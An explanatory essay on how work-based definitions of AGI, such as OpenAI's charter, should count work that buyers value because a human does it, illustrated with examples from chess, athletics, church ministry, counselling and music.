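# Work valued because a human performs it, and its place in definitions of AGI

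## AGI definitions that count work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a very wide range of tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Some researchers compare machines with people on mental abilities such as reasoning and memory, while others count the work that machines could take over. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses a definition based on work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls that definition influential, though the paper is hostile to the whole idea of AGI.

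Some paid work is hard to count because customers may be paying for a human to perform it. Suppose a robot plays the violin so well that listeners behind a curtain cannot tell it from a famous soloist. A concert hall offers both at the same price, and the audience buys tickets for the soloist. The robot can do the soloist's work if that work is playing the concerto, but no level of skill is enough if the work is giving people an evening with a human player. Anyone who measures AGI by economically valuable work has to choose one of these descriptions or justify leaving violin soloists out of the count.

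### The OpenAI charter

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, instead uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. Critics and forecasters usually discuss the charter's definition, and each part of it needs some interpretation.

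"Highly autonomous" means that the systems do the work without a person directing every step. "Outperform" excludes a machine that merely equals people. Google's definition, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) sets beside OpenAI's, requires only that AI be "at least as capable as humans", though at cognitive tasks rather than at paid work. The charter does not specify whether the machine must outperform the average worker or the best one, or whether it must also be cheaper. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists the boundaries around occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time as still open.

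Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, find it unclear what "most" means and which tasks qualify, though "most" presumably means more than half. Readings differ a good deal in practice. When researchers at Google DeepMind sorted definitions of AGI by difficulty, they matched OpenAI's to the level at which a system performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults.

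In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind see an advantage in defining AGI by "economically valuable work", because economic value offers a possible yardstick. They also doubt that it captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, even if they show up indirectly in book sales or the success of chief executives. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects on moral grounds that choosing this metric assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. A measure based on pay would give no weight to a parent's unpaid care for a child at home.

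It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The charter does not explicitly exclude it, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not have physical work in mind. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, explicitly excludes physical work. Its working definition is AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". A robot's violin playing would presumably fall outside that definition, whether or not audiences cared that the performer was human.

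In the violin case, "outperform" and "economically valuable" depend on different things. A judge could probably score performance from behind a curtain, but economic value depends on buyers, who may care who is on stage. A robot that plays better than any human soloist outperforms humans in the strict sense, but its better playing won't sell tickets to people who want to hear a human.

### Coverage and threshold

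A few terms make the problem easier to handle. A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one worker usually does together, such as bookkeeping. The denominator is the total body of work against which someone counts a machine's abilities. Coverage is the share of that total, weighted by value, that machines can do at least as well as human workers:

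coverage = (value of the work machines can do at least as well as humans) ÷ (value of all the work counted)

The threshold is the coverage a definition requires before a system qualifies as AGI, such as a majority, 90%, or 100%. Value here means wages, rather than revenue or profit, unless a source uses another measure.

The idea is older than the charter. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. This is the coverage formula with every job weighted equally and a lower standard, since "acceptable" work may be worse than a human's. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, sketched how to run the test, with machines taking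 a vocational exam for each job on a standard list of economically important jobs.

In a hypothetical economy with only three occupations, bookkeepers earn $60 million a year in total, truck drivers $30 million and concert soloists $10 million. Machines keep books and drive trucks at least as well as people do. Robots also match the soloists' playing, but audiences still want human soloists. Coverage then depends on how one treats the soloists.

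| Treatment of the soloists | Work machines can do | All work counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing well is the whole job | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| Being human is part of the job | $90 million | $100 million | 90% |
| Soloists are left out of the count | $90 million | $90 million | 100% |

With a threshold of "most" work, the machines pass on every row, so the treatment makes no difference. With a threshold of all work, or of more than 90%, they fail on the middle row and pass on the other two. Now suppose that soloists earn $60 million of the $100 million and the other two occupations share the remaining $40 million. Coverage on the middle row falls to 40%, and the machines fail even the "most" threshold, although they are no less capable than before. The effect of the treatment therefore depends on how strict the threshold is and how much of the economy consists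 of work valued because a human performs it.

The unit of counting also affects the result. Suppose machines could enter transactions and reconcile accounts but could not explain the figures to clients, and the work they could do accounted for two thirds of bookkeepers' pay. Counting by task would credit the machines with $40 million of the bookkeepers' $60 million in pay, while counting by whole occupation would credit them with nothing, because they could not do all of any bookkeeper's job. A soloist's job also combines different kinds of tasks, since the audience wants a human to perform but may not mind if a machine books the flights.

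OpenAI has built something close to a denominator in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test made of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The tasks are based on work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and the results compare the quality of the finished product with that of human experts. This is a reasonable way to test a legal brief or a spreadsheet, but a poor way to detect any value that comes from the maker, because it compares only the products.

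The lack of an agreed count began to matter in practice on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which reported scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows. These scores are shares of the tasks in each benchmark and don't show what share of the economy's work Astra can do. Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*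 noted that OpenAI had published no GDPval score with the model. The article conceded that a high score would not have proved Astra was AGI either, because GDPval consists of one-shot tasks and a job goes on for months.

### The year of the count

A definition that measures AGI by the share of work machines can do needs a date as well as a list of occupations. The economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* reports that agriculture's share of US employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other new technology. If work is measured by number of workers rather than wages, machines able to do all farm work would cover 41% of work using the 1900 figures and 2% using those for 2000.

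Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, takes this as a reason to give up on work-based definitions. He argues that once machines can do some kind of work, it becomes less valuable and people find other things to do, often things nobody could have imagined beforehand. The definition is therefore relative to one time and culture. He also calls AGI a useless concept, but the definition's relativity is enough to be a problem for the charter, which doesn't specify a date.

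Two obvious repairs are to use fixed weights, which value work by the economy of one stated year, or current weights, which value it by the economy at the time of measurement. An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows a drawback of each. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, prefers to measure after the economy has adjusted, so that AI qualifies only if it still does more than half of the valuable work at that point. A commenter replied that someone in 1800 who asked how much of the 2025 economy consists of mechanized farming would get a tiny number and wrongly conclude that farm machinery had never mattered. ParrotRobot answered that counting by the old economy also has an odd result. If ordinary software gradually took over half of today's tasks over 50 years, the definition would be met, even though this would feel like normal economic growth to the people living through it.

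Both have a point, and a stated year at least makes a claim checkable. Aguilera Briones reports that forecasters commonly use such a threshold, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. The choice of weights affects how much the violinist's work counts. If automation makes bookkeeping cheap and people spend the savings on concerts, soloists' share of the total grows under current weights but stays the same under fixed ones.

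### Feasibility and adoption

Most of the dispute concerns the difference between feasibility, which is what a machine can do, and adoption, which is what people actually use it for. An early example is Nilsson, who first required AI programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. As MIRI recounts, he then changed the test to whether we have the capability to automate those jobs, partly because many of them would vanish anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

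Morris and colleagues turned the same thought into the principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argue that showing a system can do the required tasks should be enough, whether or not anyone puts it to work. A company may leave a capable system unused for legal, ethical or social reasons, and they think those reasons should not affect whether it counts as AGI. They worry that under the charter definition they would, because economic value seems to exist only once somebody deploys the system and pays for the result.

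A capability can exist long before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists from its operational use and its wider effects on society, and note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may well spread faster, but Anthropic, another AI developer, still found a gap between the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and the tasks people use them for at work. The Decoder reported that actual use of Anthropic's model Claude fell well short of the theoretical figure in nearly all 22 occupational categories. Even the theoretical figure doesn't measure how many tasks AI can do as well as a person, because a model can speed up a task without being able to do it that well.

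Some tests of AGI measure adoption directly. According to press reports cited by Tech Trenches, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Under that standard, the robot violinist contributes nothing until people buy tickets. Under a feasibility standard, the robot seems at first to have done everything that could be required, and the empty hall seems to reflect only the audience's preferences.

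This is too quick, though. A machine might be able to drive a bus perfectly well but be barred from the job because the law requires a human driver. If the law were repealed, the machine could do the job, and passengers would get the same ride they had been paying for all along. The audience's preference for a human soloist is like the law in that it could change without any change in the robot. But the preference is also part of what makes the soloist's concert worth its price, and arguably it determines what the product is. If so, the robot offers a different product, much as a recording does, and cannot give a human concert at all. The principles in Morris and colleagues' paper do not clearly settle the question, because they exclude deployment but also call for tests built from tasks that people value, including for social and artistic reasons.

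The same difficulty comes up in sport, live performance, religious ministry, some kinds of care and luxury handicraft. Work in these fields can be called human-provenance work when buyers pay partly because a human does it and would still pay more for a human if a machine did it equally well. Some surveys of AI researchers already exclude such work by telling respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage. Judging whether they are right to do so, and whether a definition of AGI should count this work, requires knowing exactly what it is, how to tell it from work that machines simply do not yet do well enough, and how much of it there is now and would be after much more automation.

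## What it means to value work because a human does it

Under the matched-quality test, a job is human-provenance work if buyers would still pay more for a human to do it when they believe a machine would do it equally well. Such buyers value the fact that a human does the work. If they would no longer pay more, their earlier preference was for something else, such as skill or reliability. Buyers seldom get to make this comparison.

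"Equally good" here covers only the qualities a judge could assess without knowing who did the work, as listeners behind a curtain could assess the robot violinist. If it covered everything a buyer cares about, including who did the work, two versions could never be equally good and still differ in value. The other terms of the sale, such as the price and the wait, must also be the same.

Events in real markets rarely meet these conditions. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer. The reversal is suggestive, but customers got the seats and ceramic cups along with the extra staff, and perhaps faster service too, and they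 were not offered the same café and service from a machine for comparison.

### Splitting a preference in two

Suppose a client would pay up to $100 for an hour with a human counsellor and up to $40 for an hour with today's best machine. The client then learns, and believes, that a new machine gives help every bit as good as the counsellor's, and would pay up to $70 for it. Part of the original $60 difference has gone and part of it remains:

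observed difference = capability gap + provenance premium

$100 − $40 = ($70 − $40) + ($100 − $70)

Of the extra $60 for a human counsellor, $30 is the capability gap, which better engineering can remove. The other $30 is the provenance premium, which remains even at equal quality. Treating the whole $60 as evidence of a taste for human counsellors would make that taste look twice as large as it is.

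The premium does not guarantee the counsellor any work. If the counsellor charges $90 and the equally good machine costs $10, the client will choose the machine, because they come out $60 ahead with it and only $10 ahead with the counsellor. The counsellor keeps this client only by charging no more than $30 above the machine's price. Even at equal prices, the client would switch if the machine helped so much more than the counsellor that an hour with it was worth $110, although the premium at equal quality would still be $30. Daniel Susskind, an economist who has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do everything better, thinks it unlikely that people's preferences for a human are "lexicographic", meaning so absolute that no gain in quality could outweigh them.

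The premium for human work varies by buyer and can be negative. The economist Philip Trammell observes that many people prefer a ride in a driverless Waymo to one in an Uber. He makes the point in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Some of these people may think the Waymo drives better, but a passenger who likes having no stranger in the car would pay extra to be without the human.

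Economists know little about the size of these premiums across the economy. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data to sort jobs in this way do not exist. He proposed collecting them by conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which people choose among versions of a product that differ in known ways. In one version of a service, machines would do everything, and in another, a human would still do one of the tasks. This comes close to the matched-quality test if respondents are also told, and believe, that the machine does that task equally well. Otherwise, their answers would reflect both the premium and the capability gap.

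### When a machine cannot supply the product

A human can matter to a product in two ways. Sometimes the human is part of what the product is, so no machine can supply it. A human sprint title goes to the fastest human over the distance, so a robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds could not win it, even though it would be the better runner. In other cases, a machine can supply the product, but some customers prefer a human to do the work. A customer who prefers a human barista, for example, still accepts that a machine can make and serve good coffee.

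The matched-quality test requires only that someone can put a price on both versions, as the coffee drinker can. The sprint title has only one version to price. A promoter could sell tickets to a robot race, but it would be a different event from the human championship even if the robots ran at the same speeds as the humans.

Much human-provenance work is harder to classify because the answer depends on how one describes the product. Trammell holds that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, even once robots can play live music just as perfectly, or just as imperfectly if people like that. By his description, the robot violinist doesn't give a concert. A listener with a milder preference for human players might say that the robot gave a less interesting concert. The rules of athletics settle this question for sprint titles, but concerts have no such rules,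 so the answer depends on what audiences would accept as the thing they had paid for, and they may disagree.

A mild preference for human workers can be worth more money than a strict requirement for them. Only a human can win the egg-and-spoon race at a village fair, but nobody makes a living from it. A mild preference for human baristas could be worth a great deal if millions of coffee drinkers shared it.

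### Why people want a human

Susskind first distinguishes the outcome of a task, meaning what it achieves, from the process, meaning how it is done and by whom. Buyers who care only about the outcome should accept any machine that matches it, but those who care about the process may not. He then separates preferences, where people would like a human to do the work, from moral reasons, where they believe a human ought to. He identifies aesthetic, achievement and empathy reasons among the preferences.

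Aesthetic reasons are easiest to see in art. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a person painted it. Listeners to the fourth movement of Mahler's Fifth Symphony may find it beautiful and also wonder at how deeply the composer must have felt for his wife Alma, for whom he wrote it. Susskind sees the same taste in people who buy hand-brewed coffee, hand-tailored suits and handmade furniture.

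His main example of achievement is chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who later promoted a form of the game in which a human and a machine play as a team. Machines have since improved so much that Susskind doubts a human adds anything to such a team, but chess between humans is more popular than it has been for decades. This is better evidence than most, because machines have long played better than humans, so spectators who prefer human games cannot be choosing them for better moves. Susskind suggests that they enjoy watching people push their limits, and that they judge an achievement against what humans can normally do. For the same reason, he expects a race between two humanoid robots to draw much less interest than one between the best human athletes.

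Susskind divides empathy into understanding what another person feels and feeling it oneself. He thinks machines have become good at recognizing emotions, in many cases better than people, but have made no progress in feeling them. He thinks they won't unless someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. A dying patient may want both good care and someone who feels how serious the situation is.

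This patient may or may not put a provenance premium on a human carer. If the patient wants a companion who really feels something, a machine that really felt something would do, and today's machines fall short because they lack that capability. But the patient may want a fellow human, someone who will also die one day, and then even a machine with feelings would be the wrong companion. People with either preference may well say they want the human touch.

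Susskind also warns against mistaking habit for a need for empathy. Shoppers used to deal with a friendly cashier, and taxpayers with an accountant in person. Many moved to automated checkouts and tax software because they had mainly wanted to pay for their groceries and file their returns. Professionals who insist that their clients value personal contact may be right, but the fact that clients have always had it is not good evidence.

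Imas adds status and exclusivity to these reasons. He draws on René Girard, a French theorist who argued that people want things because other people want them, and suggests that some goods appeal to rich buyers because others go without. He argues that machines could reproduce the look and function of a high-end Armani suit, but that the suit's value comes from the human work in it. Wanting status is different from wanting human work, since a rare machine-made watch also confers status. To separate the two, a fair test would compare a human-made object with an equally rare machine-made one. Even then, Imas's experiments with art prints suggest that rarity may add less value to the machine-made object, because buyers think anyone could reproduce AI-made work at any time.

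### Five other reasons humans keep jobs

People can also keep a job for humans for reasons unrelated to a preference for human work, and five of these reasons are easy to mistake for that preference. The simplest is that machines are not yet good enough. A customer who refuses a robot barber may just be afraid of a bad haircut. If the customer stops objecting once sure of getting the same haircut, the refusal came from a capability gap.

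A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School suggests that much of the public's resistance to AI depends on how well it works and how much it costs. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with current AI in mind and then imagining AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. Because the imagined AI was both better and cheaper, the survey doesn't show how much of the rise was due to quality and how much to savings.

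The law may reserve a job for humans even when customers don't value having a human do it. In the earlier example of a bus that only a human may drive, passengers might be just as happy with a machine. Imas made this point to Patel about lawyers, whom licensing rules may keep in work even where clients have no preference for a human. Trammell, in the same conversation, expected such barriers to be transitional.

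Comparative advantage is less intuitive. It could keep people working even if machines were better at every task and neither laws nor customers favoured humans. In a hypothetical economy with two tasks, an hour's work might yield the following:

| | Lunches per hour | Diagnoses per hour | Diagnoses given up for each lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Human | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The machine is better at both tasks, which economists call absolute advantage. But it gives up five diagnoses for every lunch it makes, while a person gives up only a fifth of one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to use machines for diagnosis and leave lunch to humans. Susskind asks his readers to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because he would give up far more by knitting for an hour than any other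 knitter would.

The people eating these lunches would not care whether a machine or a human made them if the quality and price were the same, so there is no provenance premium. In a measure of coverage, making lunches would count as work that machines can do. Susskind points out that comparative advantage explains why some tasks would be left for people, but does not show that the wages would be enough to live on. In some of his models, wages fall to zero.

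A buyer may also want a human as a sign of quality or as someone to hold liable. A company that hires a lawyer to review a contract expects careful work and wants someone to answer for any mistakes. A test for this motive would offer the company a machine's review with the same record of accuracy and an insurer to pay for its mistakes. If the company then has no preference, it had been paying for assurance. In an experiment, buyers who are told only that the machine's work is "equally good" may still wonder whom they could sue, and a price difference caused by that worry would look like a provenance premium.

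The last lookalike, the belief that a human ought to decide, is the hardest to separate from a preference for human work. Some people would object to an AI judge even if they were sure that its sentences were as accurate and consistent as a human judge's, so the matched-quality test alone cannot distinguish their belief from a preference. It helps to ask what they want for other people. Someone who likes a human barista has no reason to mind if the next customer uses a machine, but someone who thinks that only a human may send a person to prison thinks so about every defendant, including one who would prefer a machine.

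Susskind mentions several grounds for such beliefs. Some people hold that only humans can make genuine moral judgments, some that only a human can be responsible for a decision, and others that there is a solidarity between the judge and the person judged. He treats the argument that human decisions are easier to explain as weaker, because it concerns the outcome. If machines explained their decisions better than judges do, the argument would count in favour of the machines.

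Judges and jurors illustrate the difference between legal skill and simply being a fellow citizen. Courts need judges who know the law, and a machine could match the outcome of much of their work, such as research and drafting. *Artificial Intelligence Implications for the Future of Work*, a set of webinar slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, gives judges as an example of workers who are highly exposed to AI but shielded from it by social norms and laws. Without the laws and the moral conviction behind them, parties to a lawsuit might have no reason to pay extra for a human judge. Jurors need no special skill, but if trial by jury means judgment by one's fellow citizens, a machine cannot provide it. However, jurors serve because of a political principle rather than a customer's willingness to pay, and their fees are so small that they would barely affect a denominator weighted by wages.

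Priests are a mixed case, since a congregation may both want a human priest and believe that only a human can properly hold the office. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) groups priests with judges and lawmakers, whose roles society may choose to keep for humans even after machines could fill them. He calls these jobs "nostalgic". The label depends on society's choice, so it covers a human judge even if no individual customer prefers one.

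Surveys can also fail to separate these reasons. According to Search Engine Journal, about 12% of the occupations in Friis and Riley's survey met strong moral resistance however good the AI was, among them clergy, childcare workers and athletes. Probably few people think it is morally wrong for a robot to run a race. Some respondents may have meant that a race between robots would not be athletics, which is a claim about the product rather than about morality. The survey also measured approval, which is different from willingness to pay more for a human.

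### Human-intrinsic goods and the relational sector

Economists already have names for something close to human-provenance work. Trammell writes of "human-intrinsic" goods, and Imas writes of the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly for the human involvement in them. Imas also calls such goods "artisanal", and Trammell, in a comment on Imas's essay, treats that word as a synonym for "human-intrinsic". But their examples suggest that the two categories have different boundaries.

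Trammell's examples are mostly performances, such as concerts, sport and ballet. In his Forethought essay he puts haircuts, nursing and teaching in another group, services whose need for labor has been hard to reduce. He attributes this mainly to a capability gap, meaning that human minds and hands have been far more capable than anything people could build. Imas counts nurses and teachers as relational, along with therapists, childcare workers, trainers and clergy, because he thinks their judgment, attention, warmth or presence is part of what people value. The two could agree about everything that happens in a hospital today and still classify a nurse differently, because they would disagree about what patients would want if a machine nursed equally well. Only something like a matched-quality test can settle that.

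They also tend to count in different units. Imas told Patel that the ballerina is the wrong example and proposed a doctor instead. Machines might take over the insurance forms, the calls to drug companies and every other part of the job except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more to keep a human for that, Imas would call the doctor's job relational. Suppose the conversation with the patient accounts for a tenth of a doctor's pay today. Counting by task classifies a tenth of that pay as human-provenance work, while counting by job classifies all of it that way. The relational sector can therefore look much larger than a list of performances even if everyone agrees about what patients want. Once machines have taken the other tasks, the conversation may be the doctor's whole job, and the two counts would agree.

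### A machine that nobody detects

Suppose a company charges $100 an hour for online sessions with human counsellors but secretly uses a machine. The help is just as good, and no client ever finds out. It is not obvious what, if anything, the clients failed to get.

Clients who would have paid only $70 if they had known they were talking to a machine have clearly paid too much. But a sceptic could say that they got full value, because they wanted the experience of talking to a human and had exactly that experience. The provenance premium would then be the price of believing that a human did the work, and any machine that could maintain that belief could do the whole job.

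In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon costing ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminum one that cost ten to twenty cents and worked just as well. He wrote that if close inspection showed a supposedly hand-wrought spoon to be a clever imitation, its usefulness, including the pleasure its owner took in looking at it, would immediately fall by 80 or 90%, or even more. He concluded that much of what people take for a sense of beauty is really a sense of costliness. If he was right, an owner who never discovers the truth loses little except money, since the imitation impresses dinner guests just as well.

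Veblen was illustrating a theory, though, and did not measure the fall in pleasure. He also supposed that the imitation might be detectable by its lighter weight, so it seems to have differed from the original in material as well as in how it was made. Discovering a fraud also makes people angry, which may explain some of the lost pleasure.

The sceptic's view fits status better than it fits the other reasons for wanting a human. If a robot disguised as a woman wins a marathon, the crowd may be thrilled, but the human feat they are cheering never happened, and the runner who came second has lost a title that was rightly hers. A client who wanted her counsellor to feel for her, and was unknowingly given a machine, falsely believes that someone did. In both cases people wanted something to be true and got only the belief that it was. A mother who receives letters forged in her dead son's name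 may be happier for them, but she wanted him to be alive. Likewise, if defendants have a right to a human judge, passing off a machine as one violates that right even if nobody notices.

The undisclosed twin is also a problem for any measure of AGI based on what machines earn. While clients don't know it is a machine, it earns the full human price, and the accounts show it doing a counsellor's job. Once these clients find out, they will pay no more than $70 an hour for it, although its abilities have not changed.

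## Sport, ministry, performance and handicraft

### Sport and games

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, and chess programs have since pulled far ahead of humans. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the day, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Free programs on a phone can now beat any human. Even so, the match for the human world title in December 2024 had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Ding Liren lost it to Gukesh Dommaraju after a blunder in the last game that a phone program would have caught at once.

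Chess programs have their own championships. The best known, the Top Chess Engine Championship, streams its games to programmers and enthusiasts, but it has far less prize money and press coverage than the human title match. Part of the reason could be that flawless chess is dull, since strong programs draw most of their games unless organizers force them into lopsided openings. A fairer comparison would use a machine that errs as people do. Maia, a program that researchers released in 2020, comes close because it picks the move that a human of a given strength would probably make, including mistakes. If spectators wanted only blunders and reversals, games between two copies of Maia would satisfy them, but there is little sign of demand for such games.

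Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, but many accounts are idle and most members play for fun. Those who play for fun aren't doing paid work, so they don't add to the denominator, though some pay human coaches or watch human professionals.

Cheating cases in chess show that good moves have little value on their own. The grandmaster Igors Rausis climbed towards the world's top 50 in his late fifties. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg found a phone in a toilet he had been using, and he admitted using it during a game. The International Chess Federation later stripped him of his title and banned him for six years. A phone improves anyone's moves, but using one removes the contest between two people's unaided thinking that a tournament organizer sells.

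Athletics also restricts the help competitors may have. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, limits the sole thickness of road-racing shoes to 40 millimetres because it wants results to depend on the runner rather than the shoe. When Eliud Kipchoge ran a marathon distance in 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019, the time did not count as a record, partly because rotating teams of pacemakers ran with him. Millions of people still admired the run, but official records, like sprint titles, are only for people who keep to the agreed limits.

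The rules protect the athletes' jobs, but not every job at the stadium. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls in 2025. Some fans and players regretted the change, but the tournament could still sell tennis, which it could not have done if it had replaced the players.

Humanoid robots have become good runners. In April 2025, 21 of them started a half-marathon in Beijing, in a lane fenced off from thousands of human runners, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes, while the fastest man finished in about 1 hour and 2 minutes. At the World Humanoid Robot Games that August, the best robot ran 1,500 metres in 6 minutes and 34 seconds, nearly twice the human record of 3:26. In April 2026, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the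 human world record of about 57 minutes.

These races drew crowds and worldwide press coverage. Much of the coverage was about Chinese engineering, and in 2025 a good deal of it was about robots falling over. Interest may fade with the novelty, and a handful of officially promoted events is weak evidence of what people would pay to watch every weekend.

### Ministry

A priest or minister usually performs rites, gives sermons, counsels people and runs a parish. A machine that can take over one of these duties may not be able to take over the others.

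Religious rites are the most like sprint titles. Under canons 900 and 965 of the Catholic Church's *Code of Canon Law* (1983), only a validly ordained priest can consecrate the Eucharist or absolve a penitent. Canon 861 allows anyone with the right intention to baptize in an emergency, but the Latin text specifies a human being (*homo*). Article XXIII of the Church of England's 16th-century Thirty-Nine Articles reserves public preaching and administering the sacraments for people the church has lawfully called and sent. Under Article XXVI, a sacrament has its effect even if the minister is wicked.

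Catholics also hold that a sacrament's validity doesn't depend on the minister's holiness or eloquence, so a bored priest who mumbles through Mass still celebrates it validly. Better engineering therefore wouldn't enable a machine to celebrate a valid Mass, even if it moved the congregation to tears, because the machine would lack a status that only a church can confer. Churches sometimes change who may hold that status. The Church of England, for example, first ordained women as priests in 1994. Ordaining a machine would be a much larger step, because it would raise the question of whether the minister can intend anything.

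Other traditions are more open to machines in ritual. During the Hindu festival of Ganesh Chaturthi in 2017, an engineering firm in Pune had a robotic arm wave the ceremonial lamp before an image of Ganesh. Hindus have disagreed about whether such an offering counts, however well the arm moves, because they disagree about what the rite is.

A machine can write a sermon. In June 2023 more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in the Bavarian town of Fürth that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had created almost entirely with ChatGPT. Avatars on a screen led the prayers and preached. One worshipper complained that the service had no heart and no soul, while a young pastor said he had expected worse. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV urged the priests of Rome not to prepare homilies with AI, because a homily is a way of sharing faith, which he thinks AI can never do. If he is right, a priest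 who reads out a homily written by AI has failed at part of the job, even if the text is excellent and the congregation learns more from it.

For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues first surveyed 398 visitors to Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons alongside human preachers. Visitors found the robot less credible than the human preachers, but they had not been randomly assigned to a preacher, so those who went to see Mindar may have been less devout to begin with. To avoid this problem, the second study randomly assigned 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear a sermon from either a human priest or a humanoid robot called Pepper. Those who heard Pepper found the preacher less credible, reported less religious commitment and were less willing to pass on the message or hand out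 flyers for the temple.

Pepper is a small plastic robot with a synthetic voice, so some of this is surely a capability gap. The third study comes closest to comparing human and AI preaching of equal quality. Researchers gave 274 American Christians a sermon to read and told them either that a human preacher had written it or that an advanced AI program had. Readers who thought it came from AI found it less credible, partly because they doubted that the program could think or feel. But participants in the three studies were not asked to choose between two preachers at a price. The studies show that a congregation may believe a robot less, which would presumably matter to whoever pays for the preacher.

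Counselling is less clear-cut than rites or sermons. In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional for two months. The organizers told visitors that it was an artistic experiment and could not hear confession in the sacramental sense. Still, about two thirds of the 230 or so visitors who left feedback described a spiritual experience. They were volunteers trying something new for free, so the figure doesn't show whether they would choose the avatar over a priest. Hardly anyone minds if software does the parish accounts. A congregation pays one salary for all this work, so it is hard to tell how much of the salary is for the rite.

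### Performance

Listeners already hear recordings through a machine, and they are bad at telling when a machine also composed them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a survey of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing whether images, audio or text came from people or machines. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97% could not tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Deezer labels AI tracks and so has an interest in showing that listeners need labels, but its result agrees with that of the independent survey. About 80% of Deezer's respondents wanted AI music labelled.

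It is harder to find out whether labels change what people listen to. Chen and her co-authors describe experiments by Shank and colleagues in which listeners heard excerpts composed by humans, judged whether each composer was a human or an AI, and then rated the music. They gave lower ratings to the excerpts they attributed to AI. These ratings cannot reflect a flaw peculiar to AI music, since none was played, but listeners may have guessed "AI" because they disliked an excerpt. In other studies, researchers supplied the label themselves, and labeling music as AI-made also lowered its appeal. Lower appeal does not necessarily reduce demand, because a subscriber who likes a song slightly less may still let it play.

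Market cases are no easier to interpret. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, reached about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025 before its creators acknowledged that the music was made with AI. By then the mystery was attracting listeners, so the audience figures don't measure the effect of disclosure. Stream counts for AI music are also unreliable. Deezer said in 2025 that up to 70% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties.

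Live performance is a better test of the robot violinist, and a version of that robot has existed for decades. Since the 1980s, Yamaha has sold self-playing pianos that can replay a performance on real strings. Hotels buy them for their lobbies, but concert halls still sell tickets to hear pianists. The comparison isn't perfect, since these pianos only repeat what a human once played and cannot respond to the room, but sound quality alone doesn't explain why recitals have survived.

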